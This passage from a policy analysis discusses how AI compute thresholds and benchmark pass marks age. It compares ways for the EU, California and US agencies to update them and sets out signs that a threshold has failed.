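| Gundlach | 1.6 times | 3.9 × 10²⁴ |
| The 2024 analysis | 2.7 times | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 times | 1.0 × 10²³ |
| MIRI, lower figure | 16 times | 3.9 × 10²² |
| MIRI, higher figure | 60 times | 2.8 × 10²¹ |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 1,400, so a legislature shouldn't write any one of these rates into law as an automatic yearly reduction. A regulator can get a more useful figure by testing for the dangerous ability in models below the threshold and finding the smallest training run that produced it.

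### More compute in each new model

The compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are no longer exceptional. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train and that Grok 3, released two years later, took 4.6 × 10²⁶. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is about half of GPT-4's total and about 2 per cent of Grok 3's. By mid-2025, Epoch's list of models above that threshold included one from the oil company Aramco.

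The American threshold will also cover a growing number of models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2030 figure could be as low as 61 if investment stalls or as high as 528 if it booms. Epoch concluded that regulators would have to either cope with large numbers of models or raise the threshold.

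Kumar and Manning, who forecast how many models will pass the fixed thresholds, also considered a moving threshold that covers only models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was a steady 14 to 16 new models covered each year from 2025 to 2028, whereas the number covered by a fixed threshold grows every year.

### Lowering or raising the threshold

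Greater efficiency is a reason to lower the threshold and higher spending is a reason to raise it, so the right correction depends on the rule's objective.

Some rules are meant to control a danger that doesn't shrink when better models appear, such as help with making a biological weapon, so their compute thresholds have to fall as training becomes more efficient. Other rules are meant to cover the most advanced models because nobody yet knows what those models can do, and their thresholds have to rise with the largest training runs.

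Suppose two rules, one of each kind, both start at 10²⁵. If efficiency triples and the largest runs grow fivefold each year, after four years the threshold for absolute danger should be:

10²⁵ ÷ 3⁴ ≈ 1.2 × 10²³

The threshold for the most advanced models should be:

10²⁵ × 5⁴ ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁷

The second is about 50,000 times the first, so no compromise figure could serve both objectives.

The EU AI Act leans towards the second objective, since it defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models. Article 51(3), in the text on ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary for them to "reflect the state of the art". It lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change but doesn't specify whether the thresholds should go up or down. Raising them would fit the definition, but the Act is supposed to control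 systemic risk, and a model that poses such a risk still poses it after a competitor builds a stronger one.

California's SB 53 has the same tension. It defines catastrophic risk in absolute terms, but the officials who review its definitions each year have to keep them focused on the frontier of AI.

Raising a threshold can be reasonable when the danger has fallen. If software companies have used a model to find and fix the flaws it could exploit, the model is less useful to attackers than it was at release. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* similarly accepts raising or removing a threshold once adequate protections exist or models of that size have proved safe.

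Lowering a compute threshold quickly increases the burden of regulation because many more models are covered. Epoch AI's counts from mid-2025 show about ten times as many models above 10²³ FLOP as above 10²⁵. Lowering the threshold also stops working at some point. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that regulating by compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

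A legislature with both objectives can use two thresholds. The lower one would fall over time and trigger a light duty, such as running a short set of danger tests and reporting the results. The higher one would rise as the largest training runs grow and trigger the full duties.

Some researchers would instead state the threshold in "effective compute", which adjusts for efficiency much as economists adjust prices for inflation. A law might refer to 10²⁵ operations at 2023 efficiency. This suits dangers that depend on a model's absolute capabilities, but *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that there is no agreed way to calculate effective compute. The estimates in the table differ so much that a developer and a regulator could each find a respectable method that supported their side.

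### Tests wear out as well

A pass mark on a test can go out of date even faster. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very difficult mathematics problems. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of them. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). About 14 months after the launch, Epoch declared the test saturated, meaning that the leading models score too close to the maximum for the test to tell them apart.

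Ho and colleagues use a formula that helps explain why a test is informative only for a while:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model's score depends on its capability (C), the test's difficulty (D) and how sharply scores rise as capability increases (α). An improvement in capability that raises one model's score from 50 to 73 per cent would raise another's from 95 to only 98. Scores near zero change just as little. A regulator who sets a pass mark near either end of the scale will find it hard to distinguish models with very different capabilities.

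Faulty questions make the scores even less reliable. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix problems in real software. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 82 of the 138 (59.4 per cent) had checks that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. A model that solved every problem correctly could therefore score as low as 84 per cent. Leading models had also seen some of the problems in training, which can raise a score without any gain in ability. Auditors have also found many faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark.

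Legislation takes much longer than this. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could first fine providers of general-purpose models in August 2026, more than five years later. In that time, four successive tests with the lifetime of FrontierMath Tier 4 would have stopped being useful. The compute threshold was added later, in the political agreement of December 2023, but was still two years and eight months old when the Commission could first issue fines. If efficiency tripled every year, developers would by then have needed only about a nineteenth of the original compute to reach the same ability.

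A saturated test, which every new model passes, can still be useful. If a hacking test covers attacks that would do serious damage, a model that passes it is dangerous no matter how many others pass too. But a rule meant to cover only the leading models would need a harder test, as would a developer that had relied on low scores to show that its models were safe.

Legislators can reduce the problem by naming the ability in the law and letting an agency replace the test tasks. To keep the pass mark comparable, the agency can run the old and new tests on the same models and put both on one scale, as Ho and colleagues did. But a general scale can hide specialised abilities. Ho and colleagues found that some Claude models did better on a coding test than their overall capability predicted. For a rule about hacking, the agency should therefore build its scale from hacking tests alone.

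### Ways to change the figure

A legislature can arrange for somebody to update a threshold, or for the threshold to update itself.

| Method | Speed | Legal certainty | Exposure to lobbying | Limits on delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act | Several months | High once adopted | Mostly behind the scenes, at the Commission and national governments | Can change only non-essential parts of a law |
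| California's annual review | A year or more | High, because only a new statute changes the figure | High, because a bill has to pass | None, since the legislature decides |
| Agency rulemaking | A year or more, or weeks for an interim rule | Good unless a court strikes the rule down | Moderate, and partly visible in public comments | The agency needs clear authority from a statute |
| Outside standard | Years for a first version, less for updates | Good if the law names an edition | High but hard to see, because company experts help write it | Courts may object to private bodies making law |
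| Threshold relative to the leaders | Immediate | Poor unless a regulator publishes the figure | Low after the formula is fixed | Few |
| Expiry date | Fixed in advance | Poor as the date approaches | High, because opponents only have to block renewal | None |

The Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold by delegated act, without new legislation. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months to object, and either can extend that by another three. The Commission has been slow to use this power. It listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). Two months later it still hadn't committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).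 By contrast, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) went through the full legislative process in about eight months, because companies faced duties that were about to begin. Without a similar deadline for the threshold, the quicker procedure has achieved little.

**California's review.** SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers. The department must prefer definitions that developers can apply early and outsiders can verify, two of the qualities that Bommasani and colleagues recommended. But the legislature has to pass a bill to change the definitions, and most Californian bills take effect the following January. The vetoed SB 1047 would have let a state body update the threshold itself.

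**Agency rulemaking.** American agencies normally publish a proposal and consider comments before a rule takes effect. An interim final rule takes effect before the agency considers comments, as with the 2026 rule on remote access to chips. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that Congress could expressly authorise agencies to use interim final rules to update compute thresholds. It also cites a survey in which agencies were more likely to review a rule when they had to do so at a set interval.

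A law that relies on an outside standard can refer to a particular edition or to whatever edition is current. Naming an edition gives companies certainty but ties the law to that edition even when it is out of date. Referring to the current edition keeps the law up to date but lets a standards committee change people's legal duties without a vote by elected representatives. US federal regulations must name the edition. Standards can also arrive late, as the EU's did for high-risk AI systems.

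**Relative thresholds.** A threshold set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run updates automatically, but developers have to know how much compute their competitors used. When developers don't publish enough information to calculate this, Epoch AI often infers it from test scores, and these estimates are wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The threshold can also jump when a single large model is released. On Epoch's figures, Grok 3 would have raised it to 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in February 2025, and the rule would have stopped covering Llama 3.1 405B even though that model was no safer than before. A regulator could prevent sudden changes by collecting compute figures confidentially and publishing one threshold for the coming year.

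Giving a threshold an expiry date forces legislators to reconsider it. But if they can't agree, the whole rule may lapse, and companies that dislike the rule have a reason to encourage disagreement. It is safer to let only the threshold figure expire and to have the original law name a replacement that applies if nobody chooses another.

For most compute thresholds, the legislature should probably let an agency change the threshold within set limits. The statute should state whether the rule concerns an absolute level of danger or the most advanced models, because that determines which way the threshold should move. It could allow the agency to change the threshold by up to a factor of ten at a time, after an annual review and with six months' notice to developers. It should also specify what happens to existing models, because when a threshold falls, a developer may need test records for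 a model it trained two years earlier and never expected to be covered.

### Signs that a threshold has failed

If developers ignored a compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations, about as many models should fall between 8 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ as between 10²⁵ and 1.25 × 10²⁵, because both ranges span a factor of 1.25. If a regulator finds 12 models in the lower range and 3 in the upper, some developers are probably limiting their training runs or choosing low compute estimates to stay under the threshold. A split at least that lopsided towards the lower range would happen by chance less than 2 per cent of the time.

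The regulator can see this only if it has figures for models that the main duties don't cover. In the EU, most providers of smaller general-purpose models must record training compute in documentation that the AI Office can request, but California has no similar requirement.

When developers keep their models just below a compute threshold, lowering it is a poor response because they can stay just below the new one too. Nvidia similarly designed chips to fall below the new limits when American officials revised their chip restrictions. Adding a second criterion or letting officials designate individual models is better.

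The agency should review the rule after even one serious incident involving a model below the threshold, or when a test shows that such a model has dangerous capabilities. If the model fell below the threshold because training had become more efficient, the agency can lower the threshold. If it was a specialised biological tool, or an ordinary model with unusually good software around it, a lower threshold would cover many harmless models and might still miss the next dangerous one.

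A threshold may be too low if most of the models it covers are harmless. In the EU, a run of successful challenges to the presumption of systemic risk would suggest this. Regulators should judge whether models are harmless by what they can do without safeguards, because a lack of incidents may mean that the rule's duties are working. A rule can be worth keeping even when nine out of ten of the models it covers are harmless, if missing a dangerous model would do far more harm than reviewing a harmless one.

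Sometimes the measure itself has stopped working, and changing the threshold won't help. This may be happening if newer models are regularly more capable than older ones that used more compute, or if a test ranks models quite differently from the specialists who use them. Bommasani and colleagues advise legislators to provide for replacing the measure as well as the threshold. Article 51(3) only partly does this, since it lets the Commission supplement the Act's benchmarks and indicators but apparently not remove the presumption based on training compute. The shift towards inference compute that Ansari describes may make it necessary to replace training compute as the measure.
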